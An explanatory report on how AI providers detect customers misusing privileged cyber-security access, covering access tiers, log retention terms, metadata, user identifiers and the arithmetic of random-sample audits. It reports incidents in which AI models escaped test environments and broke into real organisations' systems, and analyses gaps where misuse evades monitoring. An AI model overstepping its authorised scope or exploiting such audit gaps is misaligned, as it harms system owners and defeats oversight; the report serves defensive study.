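# How AI providers detect misuse of privileged access by their customers

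## What privileged access is and what counts as misusing it

AI providers, the companies that run AI models and sell access to them, give some customers privileged access. Anthropic, OpenAI and others vet these customers and then let them use stronger models, lift some of the automatic blocks that apply to the public, or agree not to store what they write. Many of these customers work in computer security. They need to know how an attacker would break a system in order to defend it, so they ask models for things that a provider would rather not give to someone it hasn't vetted.

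Providers vet customers before granting access, but misuse can begin long afterward. An employee of a vetted firm may use the model against a system that nobody asked the firm to test, or a thief may steal the firm's login. The provider then has to detect the misuse from whatever records and warning signs it has. This is harder because it has deliberately removed many of the blocks that would have stopped the same request from anyone else.

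### How customers reach a model, and what stops them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Customers can use them through a chat product such as Claude or ChatGPT. They can also have their own software send requests through an application programming interface (API), often with a key, a long secret string that identifies the account. Cloud companies offer the same models on their own platforms. Claude, for example, is available on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. Some people use a frontier model inside another firm's product, such as a coding tool, without dealing with the model's provider.

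These routes differ in how much the provider knows about the person using the model. With a personal chat subscription, the paying customer and the person typing are usually the same. A firm that builds a product on the API is a downstream customer with its own users, and the provider may know the firm well but know nothing about those users. The end user, meaning whoever or whatever sends the request, may also be an agent. An agent is a program in which the model plans a task and carries it out step by step, running commands and reading the results, sometimes for hours after its user's last instruction.

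Providers train their models to refuse clearly harmful requests from ordinary users. They also run classifiers, automated systems that sort requests or responses into categories such as harmful and harmless, and that can cut an exchange off. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, and that it was still trying to reduce false alarms on secure coding. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model open to the public, gives one reason for such broad blocking. Because the model is so capable, the company chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. Ordinary users can still review code, patch known flaws and look for weaknesses in their own source code, but those who take malware apart or check whether a flaw is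 exploitable can expect interruptions.

### Three forms of privilege

Privileged access takes three forms, and a customer can have one without the others. The provider may give the customer a stronger model that the public cannot use, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos line or OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. It may loosen the blocks for that customer on a model that is available to everyone. Or it may agree to store less of the customer's data, up to zero data retention (ZDR), which means it does not keep prompts and responses after processing them.

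Privileged access often matters more for the blocks it removes than for any added model capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group in May 2026 and explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that the preview was not meant to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. The company had mainly trained it to be more permissive. In September 2026, Anthropic's public Opus 5.5 matched or beat its restricted Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation reported in the system card, according to the company. On those tests, the main difference between vetted customers and the public was what the safeguards allowed them to do.

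A customer can also have more than one form of privileged access. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to accept data retention, but it lets an organisation with an existing exemption for certain models use the programme with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI decides on cyber access and ZDR separately, so a customer granted cyber access does not automatically get ZDR. Customers are therefore hardest to monitor when they have a strong model, few blocks and no stored content.

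### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving Mythos to a group of organisations that secure critical software. At the same time, it also ran an early Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on other Claude models for vetted security teams. On October 6 it merged the two into one programme with three tiers. The terms below come from Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. They refer to exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, and penetration tests, which are attacks on a system that its owner has agreed to so that flaws can be found before real attackers find them.

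| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, offensive tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
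| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls the applicant attests to | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, weekly key replacement, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
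| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs something like a recognised accreditation or public credit for a recent vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a redacted report or client reference from the past twelve months. For Specialized Access, the company and the US government review each applicant together, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* also reported. Defense Access is much easier to get. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and an individual researcher with a paid plan and a photo ID can apply, so the company is bound to know rather little about some of the people in that tier.

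Anthropic checks some of these requirements itself. An administrator must assign the grant to a particular workspace in the developer console, and the workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within it. In the two upper tiers, the organisation may add only people from the team named in its application. The help page is inconsistent about API keys in those tiers. Its list of controls allows keys that are replaced weekly, but its console instructions require administrators to turn keys off altogether. On December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access and start requiring phishing-resistant login.

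A grant covers work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure. A member that wants to serve clients must apply again for each service. Anthropic will approve a managed service, in which the member's staff run the model and the client gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It will also approve some defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, if data retention is on. It does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves. Serving anyone without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

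Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Anthropic loosens only its cyber safeguards, so a member with the highest tier who asks about dangerous pathogens meets the same biology safeguards as the public. On Opus 5.5, those are the expanded safeguards that the company first applied to Claude Fable 5. Access for biologists is separate, and a cyber grant does not show that anyone has vetted its holder for that access.

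### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its counterpart in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) summarises the principle that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. The scheme is now part of the Daybreak product suite and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks) and controlled vulnerability research, and can give access to OpenAI's specialised cyber models. The most capable, GPT-6 Cyber, requires its own additional approval.

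Anthropic attaches a grant to a workspace or a role, while OpenAI adds a switch for each request. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for a user or project, and on recent models the user then has to turn it on for the request. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, while Red loosens them on both. This setup is fiddly for customers, but it may help an auditor distinguish requests made with the switch on from the same employee's everyday use.

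Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults, have a paid plan, verify their identity and hold a physical security key, a requirement that OpenAI extended to existing members from October 1, 2026. OpenAI bars every Daybreak customer from reselling, proxying or embedding the access, or otherwise extending it to outside users. Firms that want to serve clients go through a partner programme instead. According to Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026), OpenAI named sixteen companies when it expanded that programme in August, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco. These companies use the models on their clients' systems without giving clients access to the models. This arrangement is close to Anthropic's managed service, although the safeguards vary by engagement.

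Neither company presents vetting as sufficient. OpenAI states in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse.

### What a grant changes

Anthropic has measured the difference its tiers make. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test from the company Irregular with ten challenges, each a cyber operation in several stages. *CyScenarioBench* argues that older benchmarks set isolated tasks and so miss the uncertainty and the chains of dependent steps in a real attack. Anthropic set the safeguards as they would be for a given customer and gave the model five attempts at each challenge, for 50 trials per setting.

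Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports the results. Without a grant, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded (8 per cent). Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34 (68 per cent). The other 16 failed because the model was not capable enough. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeds 67.6 per cent of the time with no safeguards at all. That figure cannot come from a single set of 50 trials, since it would need 33.8 successes, but it still shows that Red Team Access is practically the same as having no cyber safeguards on this test.

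The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only ten challenges, and five attempts at the same challenge are not independent of one another. Also, a Defense Access trial blocked "at some point" had got past the first prompt, so a user in that tier may collect some useful output before being blocked. The broad pattern is still too stark to be an accident. A provider that relied on blocks to detect a dishonest member of the Red Team tier would have detected nothing in these 50 attack scenarios, because none triggered a block. Classifiers can still flag activity silently where they no longer block it, but someone has to review the flags.

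OpenAI's figures show a similar jump at a different level of access. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that, as of August 2026, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol would fulfil 1.5 per cent of security requests, the same model with Daybreak Blue 2.0 per cent, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 per cent. Since OpenAI recommends Blue for most everyday defensive work, the test requests were presumably well towards the offensive end. If so, Blue barely increases the share of the riskiest requests that are fulfilled, while Red allows nearly all of them, so a provider with limited time for audits has good reason to spend most of it on the upper tier.

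### Four kinds of misuse

Privileged access is misused when someone uses a valid grant for a purpose the provider did not approve, or when someone outside the approved group uses it. Misuse does not require malice. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy is similar. It covers dual-use activity (work that serves both attack and defence) carried out with malicious intent, but also activity without proper authorisation or "in excess of granted authorization". A well-meaning but careless tester can therefore break the policy by acting without authorisation or exceeding it.

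The clearest case is an approved user who exceeds the approved purpose. Suppose a consultant hired to test a bank's website finds a link to one of the bank's suppliers and has the model attack the supplier as well. The consultant, the account and most of the work are legitimate, but the contract doesn't cover the supplier. An applicant who lied to get access also exceeds the approved purpose, because the provider approved the purpose on the form, not the one the applicant had in mind.

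A thief with valid credentials is a different problem because the customer is a victim. Most of the security controls in the table address it. For example, if keys are replaced weekly, a stolen key works for at most seven days, or three and a half on average if the theft is equally likely at any point in the key's life. This helps, but an agent can do a great deal in three days, and a thief who controls an employee's computer may collect the next key too.

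Customers can also pass their access on. A firm might resell it, route a stranger's requests through its own account, or build it into a product without approval. The requests then come from the right account with the right credentials, but the provider never vetted the person behind them. Anthropic considers this risk before granting access. The October 2026 version of its help page *Cyber Verification Program* listed among its grounds for caution the risks that someone diverts the capabilities or compels the customer to give access. Anthropic is even more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This kind of misuse is hard to spot because providers approve some arrangements that look much like it. The sixteen Daybreak partners, for example, have permission to run the model for other people's benefit.

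Finally, an agent can exceed its user's instructions. For example, a user asks it to test one system, and it breaks into another in pursuit of that goal. The known examples occurred in AI laboratories' own tests, not in customers' use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company has since trained that model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

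When an agent oversteps without being told to, it is fair to call that an accident rather than misuse for the purpose of assigning blame, but the distinction matters less for detection. Whether or not the user ordered the attack, the owner of the invaded system suffers the same intrusion, and the provider at first sees a privileged account attacking a system it had no legitimate reason to access. The provider learns what the user ordered only afterwards, if it can see the instructions at all.

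None of the four kinds of misuse requires anyone to bypass a safeguard, so all four could occur even if a provider's models resisted every jailbreak. A jailbreak gets an answer that the provider meant to block, whereas misuse of privileged access gets one that the provider meant to give to someone else or for another purpose. The two can occur together, as when a member with Defense Access uses a jailbreak to get the exploit work reserved for Red Team Access.

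### The same request from two testers

Two prompts in OpenAI's May 2026 announcement show how hard the definition is to apply. In the first, the user asks for a working demonstration of an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used kit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit. In the second, the user asks the model to try the exploit on a live website by running `uname`, a harmless command that prints the name and version of the operating system. Anyone who can run it on someone else's machine could generally run harmful commands too. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into the test service.

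Suppose two testers with the top level of access send that follow-up prompt word for word, naming the same website, but only one has a signed letter from the site's owner. By the definition above, the tester without the letter is misusing the grant, while the other is using it as intended. Their requests are identical, and the model's replies very likely are too.

Any classifier that sees only the text therefore has to give the same verdict on identical requests from a tester with permission and a tester without, so it is wrong about one of them. If 200 identical requests arrive in a month, 198 from testers with permission and 2 from testers without, a rule that passes them all misses both cases of misuse. A rule that flags them all catches both but also casts suspicion on 198 people who did nothing wrong. In general, if a share *q* of the senders lack permission, the lowest error rate that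 any text-only rule can reach is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. Here that is 1 per cent, but the rule that achieves it passes every request and so catches no misuse.

Additional text in a prompt is better at exposing misuse than at ruling it out. The tester with the letter could paste it into the prompt, but the other tester could paste a forgery. Someone who writes that the site's owner must not find out has revealed misuse, and Anthropic forbids requests with stated malicious intent in every tier, but few people state such intent. Milder requests are also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a patch or before a break-in.

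The facts that separate the two testers lie outside the conversation. OpenAI listed them when it explained what wider access would require: who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. A provider can often establish who holds the account. It can sometimes work out who owns the target, because a domain name has a registered owner and many companies publish which of their systems outsiders may test. The permission is usually a private document between the tester and the client. When an in-house red team applies for access, Anthropic asks it to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That is a general assurance about how the team works, and the approval for any particular test stays in the customer's files.

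## What records of customer use a provider can examine

A provider that suspects misuse has to start with its own records, because any letter authorising a security test is in the customer's files. The customer's contract largely determines what those records contain, which may be every prompt from the past month or little more than billing records.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of privileged use that an audit can reach. An auditor can reach a request only if the provider recorded it, still holds the record, can trace it to a user, and may have a person or a program read it. Let *r* be the share of requests that the provider records, *h* the share of recorded requests that it still holds at the time of the audit, *t* the share of those that it can trace to a user, and *v* the share of the traceable ones that it may review. Coverage is then

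*C* = *r* × *h* × *t* × *v*

Suppose a customer sends 1,000 requests. The provider records 60 per cent of them (600), still holds 95 per cent of those (570) and can trace 90 per cent of what it holds (513). If it is allowed to review all 513, coverage is about 51 per cent.

Each share must count only the records that met the earlier conditions. Suppose 90 per cent of all 1,000 requests carry a code for the user, including all 400 that the provider never recorded. Then only 500 of the 600 recorded requests carry a code, which is 83 per cent, and coverage drops to 47.5 per cent.

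An audit of content cannot find misuse outside its coverage. If misuse is spread evenly over the 1,000 requests, a perfect audit finds about 51 of every 100 cases. But people who misuse their access have a reason to avoid being recorded, and sometimes they can. OpenAI, for example, lets approved customers set storage separately for each project, so an employee with access to two projects could pick the one with ZDR. If 70 of 100 cases are in unrecorded traffic, the losses of 5 and 10 per cent still apply to the other 30, and a perfect audit finds about 26. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on recall only if misuse is no more common in the gaps than elsewhere.

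The share of records a provider can still examine depends on how often it audits them. If it deletes records after *T* days, audits every *A* days, and use is steady, each audit covers a fraction *T*/*A* of the records created since the last one, or all of them if *A* is no greater than *T*. If records are kept for 30 days, an audit about every 32 days covers about 95 per cent of them, while a quarterly audit covers a third. A victim may complain months after an attack, when the provider has already deleted the relevant records unless someone preserved them in time.

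Coverage also depends on whether software or staff examine the records. Some contracts let programs analyse records that the provider's staff may not open, and others let staff open only records that a classifier has flagged. An automated audit can therefore cover every record in a store even when staff are not allowed to review a random sample of them.

### Storage terms at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

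The table summarises the terms OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft publish for business use of their models. It covers the content these companies keep for abuse monitoring, which means checking for breaches of their rules.

| Terms | Content kept | Usual maximum | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Prompts and responses on nearly all API services | 30 days | Programs and staff |
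| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR | None, apart from rare image and file cases | None | No one after processing, apart from those cases |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | Not stated | Programs and staff |
| Google's ordinary models, online terms | Prompts, if classifiers detect suspicious activity | 90 days | Programs and staff |
| Google's ordinary models, Master Agreement | None by default | None | No one after processing |
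| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses | 30 days | Programs; staff for flagged prompts under the online terms only |
| Other firms' "Advanced AI" on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses | 30 days | Programs; staff for flagged prompts |
| Microsoft, default | Prompts and responses held for human review | Not stated | Programs; staff if flagged or part of a suspicious pattern |
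| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring | None | None | No one after processing |

OpenAI may keep its default logs beyond 30 days if the law requires it, or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. With OpenAI's approval, a customer can use Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention (ZDR), both of which keep the customer's content out of these logs. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI's Responses API still saves responses for at least 30 days by default, but ZDR turns this off. The saved responses are a form of application state, which OpenAI describes as data kept to carry out the customer's task, so an auditor can't assume permission to search them for misuse.

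Some content remains even under zero data retention (ZDR). Ineligible services, including file storage and OpenAI's agents service, may keep application state until the customer deletes it, and a dishonest user with the right permissions can delete it too. OpenAI also scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected image for manual review, whatever the customer's settings.

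Safety Retention allows OpenAI to withdraw Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a particular customer for particular models where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. But it cannot recover content it has already discarded, and it must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which warns a dishonest firm. Safety Retention is therefore more useful against a rogue employee or a thief inside an honest firm, provided that person doesn't see the notice.

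The records Google can examine depend on the customer's contract and the model. Large customers typically sign a Google Cloud Master Agreement in place of the online terms. When staff at a bank with this agreement use an ordinary Gemini model, Google by default logs none of their prompts for abuse monitoring. When they use Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google Cloud may log prompts and responses inside the bank's own cloud environment and analyse them automatically, but its employees may not read them. Part of that analysis turns the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that a program can compare to find recurring text. If the bank uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos through Google, Google logs everything and its employees may assess flagged prompts.

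Mythos falls under Google's rules for "Advanced AI", which also cover Claude Fable and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. A customer is exempt only if the model's developer offers ZDR for that model and approves the project. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last updated in May 2026, lets Google store records outside the customer's account for up to 60 days, with human review where necessary, and it overrides conflicting terms in the customer's agreement. Google's newer documentation gives 30 days. The most likely explanation is that Google now deletes the records after 30 days but has kept the contractual right to store them for 60, so an auditor should plan on 30.

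Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, among others, on its Foundry platform. When its systems find signs of abuse there, they may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. By default, programs, including language models, review the sample and do not store it. Employees also review content where necessary, but Microsoft lets them open only content that its systems have flagged or linked to a potentially abusive pattern.

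Under modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft does not store a customer's prompts and responses or have people review them. Programs may still check the prompts and responses as they pass through, and if they detect signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to turn human review back on. In a 2025 version of its guidance, Microsoft acknowledged that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. For previews of new features, Microsoft may store content and have employees review what its systems flag, unless the preview's terms exclude this.

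Microsoft no longer states how long it keeps content for human review. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that the company had removed a sentence specifying retention of up to 30 days for all prompts. Without a number, an outsider can't estimate *h* for Microsoft.

When a provider sells a model through a cloud company, the cloud company may control the records of its use. Microsoft promises not to make Foundry customers' prompts or responses available to OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot examine them even if Microsoft keeps them. Someone OpenAI bans could keep using its models through Foundry until Microsoft noticed independently or the two companies compared names. Anthropic can examine such records for its strongest models on Google Cloud, because customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share their logged prompts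 and responses with Anthropic.

### What remains without the content

A provider that discards every prompt still needs some records to run its service and bill customers. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for records that contain no customer content, such as account details, usage statistics and billing information. A provider can count tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and customers pay for. Its servers also register when each request arrives and from which network address. OpenAI's interface for administrators separates usage by type, with different records for code-interpreter sessions, file searches and web searches, for example. Billing records usually outlast prompts because companies need them for their accounts.

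Classifier outputs are the most informative of these records. A classifier can assess a prompt while the model processes it and save only a category and a score, which OpenAI treats as metadata rather than content. However, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for ZDR customers assess each interaction individually. Once a prompt is discarded, OpenAI cannot run a better classifier on it later, and nobody can check whether an earlier flag was a false alarm.

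Records of this kind are useful for detecting when an account may have changed hands. For example, a team of ten penetration testers might use about 4 million tokens each working day, nearly all from the office network, and then 40 million one Saturday night from a rented server abroad. A thief may have the key, somebody may be reselling the access, or a tester may well have left an agent running on an authorised job. The auditor has good reason to call the customer, but these records don't show what the model was asked to do.

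Metadata is much less useful for detecting an approved user who exceeds the approved purpose. The consultant who attacks the bank's supplier as well as the bank does both from the same desk, during the same hours, and probably with a similar number of tokens, so the two activities may look identical in the metadata.

### Users behind the customer

Network addresses and account names help only if they belong to the person using the model. When a firm builds a product on the API, its own servers usually send the requests, so the provider sees one account and one set of addresses for all of the product's users. For this reason, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, distinguishes the developer, the deployer and the end user. Ansari also explains that identity checks are harder here than for model training, because a company renting computers to train a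 large model is a big, identifiable customer with a long job, while requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers and often come from software.

A provider may be unable to identify who misused privileged access even when the customer is not allowed to share that access with outsiders. For example, a firm can route requests from dozens of approved employees through an internal tool with a single key. The provider can then trace an attack to the firm, but not to the employee who sent it.

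Safety identifiers narrow this gap. A safety identifier is a stable code that the customer attaches to each request to show which end user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code by hashing a username or email address, which means running it through a function that always gives the same output for the same input but is hard to reverse. For visitors who haven't logged in, the customer can send a session code instead. OpenAI doesn't need to learn the person's name, because the customer can look up whose code it is if OpenAI reports it as suspicious.

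User identifiers can make misuse easier to spot. Suppose a product has 2,000 users who each send 50 requests a day, and one of them sends nothing but attack requests. Those 50 requests make up 0.05 per cent of the account's 100,000, which a provider could easily overlook or put down to classifier errors. If the provider sorts requests by user identifier, it can see that one user is sending only attacks.

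Identifiers also let OpenAI block one person instead of a whole organisation. Otherwise, an organisation that repeatedly exceeds OpenAI's risk thresholds for GPT-5 gets errors and a warning, and loses access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. So far, OpenAI has described blocking individuals for suspicious biology and chemistry requests, so identifiers may be more useful to someone auditing cyber access for tracing users than for blocking them. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also recommends identifiers to developers who need to tie uploads to particular users.

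All of this relies on the customer. OpenAI recommends identifiers for products with individual users but does not require them. The identifiers do not carry over between its APIs or between sessions, so a developer who forgets to resend one splits a person's activity into unconnected pieces. A dishonest customer can give every user the same identifier, or give one user a new identifier for every request. OpenAI warns customers that they must stop blocked users from opening another account. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and concluded that most have the technology in place but are effective only if the deployer cooperates and the user is not too capable.

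Some developers reach models through an intermediary, and some intermediaries help by passing identifiers on to the provider. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many models, passes them on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, even when a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock serves the model, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. But Vercel's customers have to set the identifier first.

Others resell access less openly. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) examined 28 endpoints on six relay platforms, which take a user's payment and decide themselves which model answers each request. The study tested whether buyers get the model they pay for, but it also confirms that such intermediaries exist. If a relay obtains a privileged account, the provider may see one busy customer when hundreds of unknown people are using the account. Google's contract for Advanced AI requires authorised resellers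 to impose equivalent terms on their customers and to let Google enforce them. The contract gives Google someone to hold responsible, but it can't make an unauthorised relay disclose its users.

### Why the most trusted customers have often left the fewest records

Providers have usually reserved exemptions from storage for the customers they trust most. OpenAI approves them case by case. Microsoft offers modified abuse monitoring only to customers and partners that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme. Google exempts customers with a Master Agreement from prompt logging on its ordinary models, and an earlier version of the Google Cloud rules also exempted customers who paid by invoice. ChatGPT's consumer plans never had zero data retention, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted. A provider could therefore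 hold fuller records of use by a hobbyist on a monthly subscription than by a defence contractor.

There are good reasons not to store or monitor some customers' prompts. OpenAI's large customers handle health data, financial records and unpublished research, and many have promised their own clients not to let outsiders keep copies. Microsoft recognises that some customers may not have the right to let it store and read their prompts. Storing prompts from security work is also dangerous, since a provider that kept every penetration test would hold a list of unrepaired holes in other companies' systems. Ansari argues that monitoring each query intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Vetted firms also probably have a lower misuse rate, because they could lose their contracts and often have their own security teams.

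Customers who misuse a model less often may still leave more misuse that no audit of content can find. Suppose one request in 10,000 from ordinary customers is misuse, and the provider can examine the content of 90 per cent of their requests. Per million requests, that makes 100 cases of misuse, 10 of them hidden from an audit. Now suppose only one request in 50,000 from trusted customers is misuse, but the provider can examine none of their content. They produce 20 cases per million requests, all hidden. Their misuse rate would have to be less than a tenth of the ordinary rate to leave fewer hidden cases. The provider cannot easily check whether it is, because it would need the missing records. Each hidden case can also do more damage when the customer has privileged access.

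The arguments for exemption are stronger against letting the provider's staff read a customer's work than against keeping any record at all, particularly for models that will write a working exploit on request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic requires business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, while OpenAI is testing a system meant to detect misuse across interactions without giving up zero data retention. Some of the advanced models that Microsoft sells may have stricter conditions for turning off monitoring.

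Google's rules for Claude Opus reverse the old pattern by tying logging to looser safeguards. Ordinary use of a recent Opus model falls outside the Advanced AI terms, but if a project turns on the looser safeguards of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, Google logs every prompt and response. Google has made a smaller change for its own Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). It now keeps a record of use by customers with a Master Agreement, but its employees still have no right to read that record.

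## Random-sample audits

A provider that keeps every prompt has far more than its staff can read. In a random-sample audit, staff review a randomly chosen set of records, whether or not those records look suspicious. A program can also do the review, and the sampling arithmetic is the same.

The main merit of random-sample audits is that they can find misuse nobody thought to look for. A classifier trained to recognise malware will miss a firm that resells its access, and a rule that flags activity at odd hours will miss a dishonest employee who works normal hours. A random sample picks up such cases in proportion to how common they are, though the reviewer still has to recognise the misuse.

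### The chance of catching a misuser

Suppose an auditor selects each recorded request with probability *f*, independently of the rest, and a reviewer who reads a misuse request recognises it with probability *s*. The audit catches any particular misuse request with probability *fs* and misses it with probability 1 − *fs*. If a user makes *k* such requests, the audit misses them all with probability (1 − *fs*)^*k*. The chance of catching the user at least once is therefore

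*P* = 1 − (1 − *fs*)^*k*

The table gives the result for a perfect reviewer (*s* = 1).

| Misuse requests (*k*) | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An audit of one request in a thousand will probably catch someone who misuses the model all day for weeks, but it has only a 5 per cent chance of catching someone who misuses it 50 times. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the provider must audit a fraction *f* of requests such that (1 − *f*)^50 = 0.05. This gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8 per cent, which means reading 58 times as many requests. When *f* is small, an audit needs about 3/(*fs*) misuse requests to have a 95 per cent chance of detection, where *s* is the chance that a reviewer recognises misuse in an audited request.

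Detection is less likely when reviewers overlook misuse or records are missing. If reviewers recognise only half the misuse they read, the provider must double the sample to 11.6 per cent to keep the same chance of detection. *k* counts only the requests that the audit can reach. With coverage of 51 per cent, as in the earlier example, the audit can reach only about 25 of a user's 50 misuse requests, and a 0.1 per cent sample catches that user 2.5 per cent of the time.

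The formula also implies that an audit takes an average of 1/(*fs*) misuse requests to catch the first one, or 1,000 requests with a perfect reviewer and a 0.1 per cent sample. A thief who sends 50 a day would go undetected for about 20 days, even if reviewers read each selected request immediately.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of recognising misuse in each request, which is often untrue. A tester without permission can send the same words as a tester with it, and reading more of them does not help. Suppose half of all misusers write requests that any reviewer would recognise as misuse, and the other half write requests that no reviewer would. The average *s* is 0.5, so for 1,000 misuse requests and a 1 per cent sample the formula gives a detection rate of 99 per cent. The true rate is 50 per cent, and a larger sample would not raise it, because the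 audit already catches practically all of the first group and cannot catch any of the second.

Random sampling is poor at catching rare, severe acts. When *k* is 1, the chance of detection is *fs*, so a provider that wants a 95 per cent chance of catching a single disastrous request has to read at least 95 per cent of all requests. A request that helps to shut down a power grid is as likely to enter the sample as a request to fix a typo. Attacks by agents are a little easier to catch, because an attack in many steps leaves many records. If an agent calls the model 400 times during a break-in, a 0.1 per cent sample of requests has a 33 per cent chance of including at least one of those calls, though the break-in may well be over by the time anyone reads it.

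### Requests, sessions, users or organisations

An auditor can sample single requests, whole sessions, users or organisations. Larger units give the reviewer more context but concentrate the review on fewer people.

Suppose 75 approved users, the most that Anthropic allows in its Red Team tier, each send 200 requests a month, and the provider can read 3,000 of the 15,000. It could pick 15 users at random and read all their requests. If one of the 75 is misusing access and reviewers recognise all the misuse they read, the provider has a 20 per cent chance (15/75) of finding that person. If two are misusing it, the chance of finding at least one is 36 per cent (1 − (60/75 × 59/74)).

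The provider could instead read a random fifth of everybody's requests. A misuser with 50 recognisable misuse requests would almost certainly appear in the sample, since the chance of missing all 50 is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. If there is only one misuse request, both designs have a 20 per cent chance of including it.

Sampling users is better than sampling requests only when single requests reveal very little. In this example, the two designs are equally good when a reviewer recognises about 2 per cent of misuse requests in isolation. Below that, reading 15 users' complete records finds more misuse. A rate that low is quite plausible for privileged security work, where a reviewer can't judge a request to scan a server without knowing whose server it is. Sampling users also gives everyone the same chance of review, whereas a sample of requests comes mostly from the busiest users.

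A session, meaning one continuous conversation or agent run, is often the smallest unit that shows what the user was trying to achieve. But if someone misusing their access makes 50 requests, all in one session, a 0.1 per cent sample of sessions has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including that session, while a 0.1 per cent sample of requests has about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50. Sampling whole organisations makes sense for questions that cannot be answered from one employee's records, such as whether everyone using a grant belongs to the team named in the application.

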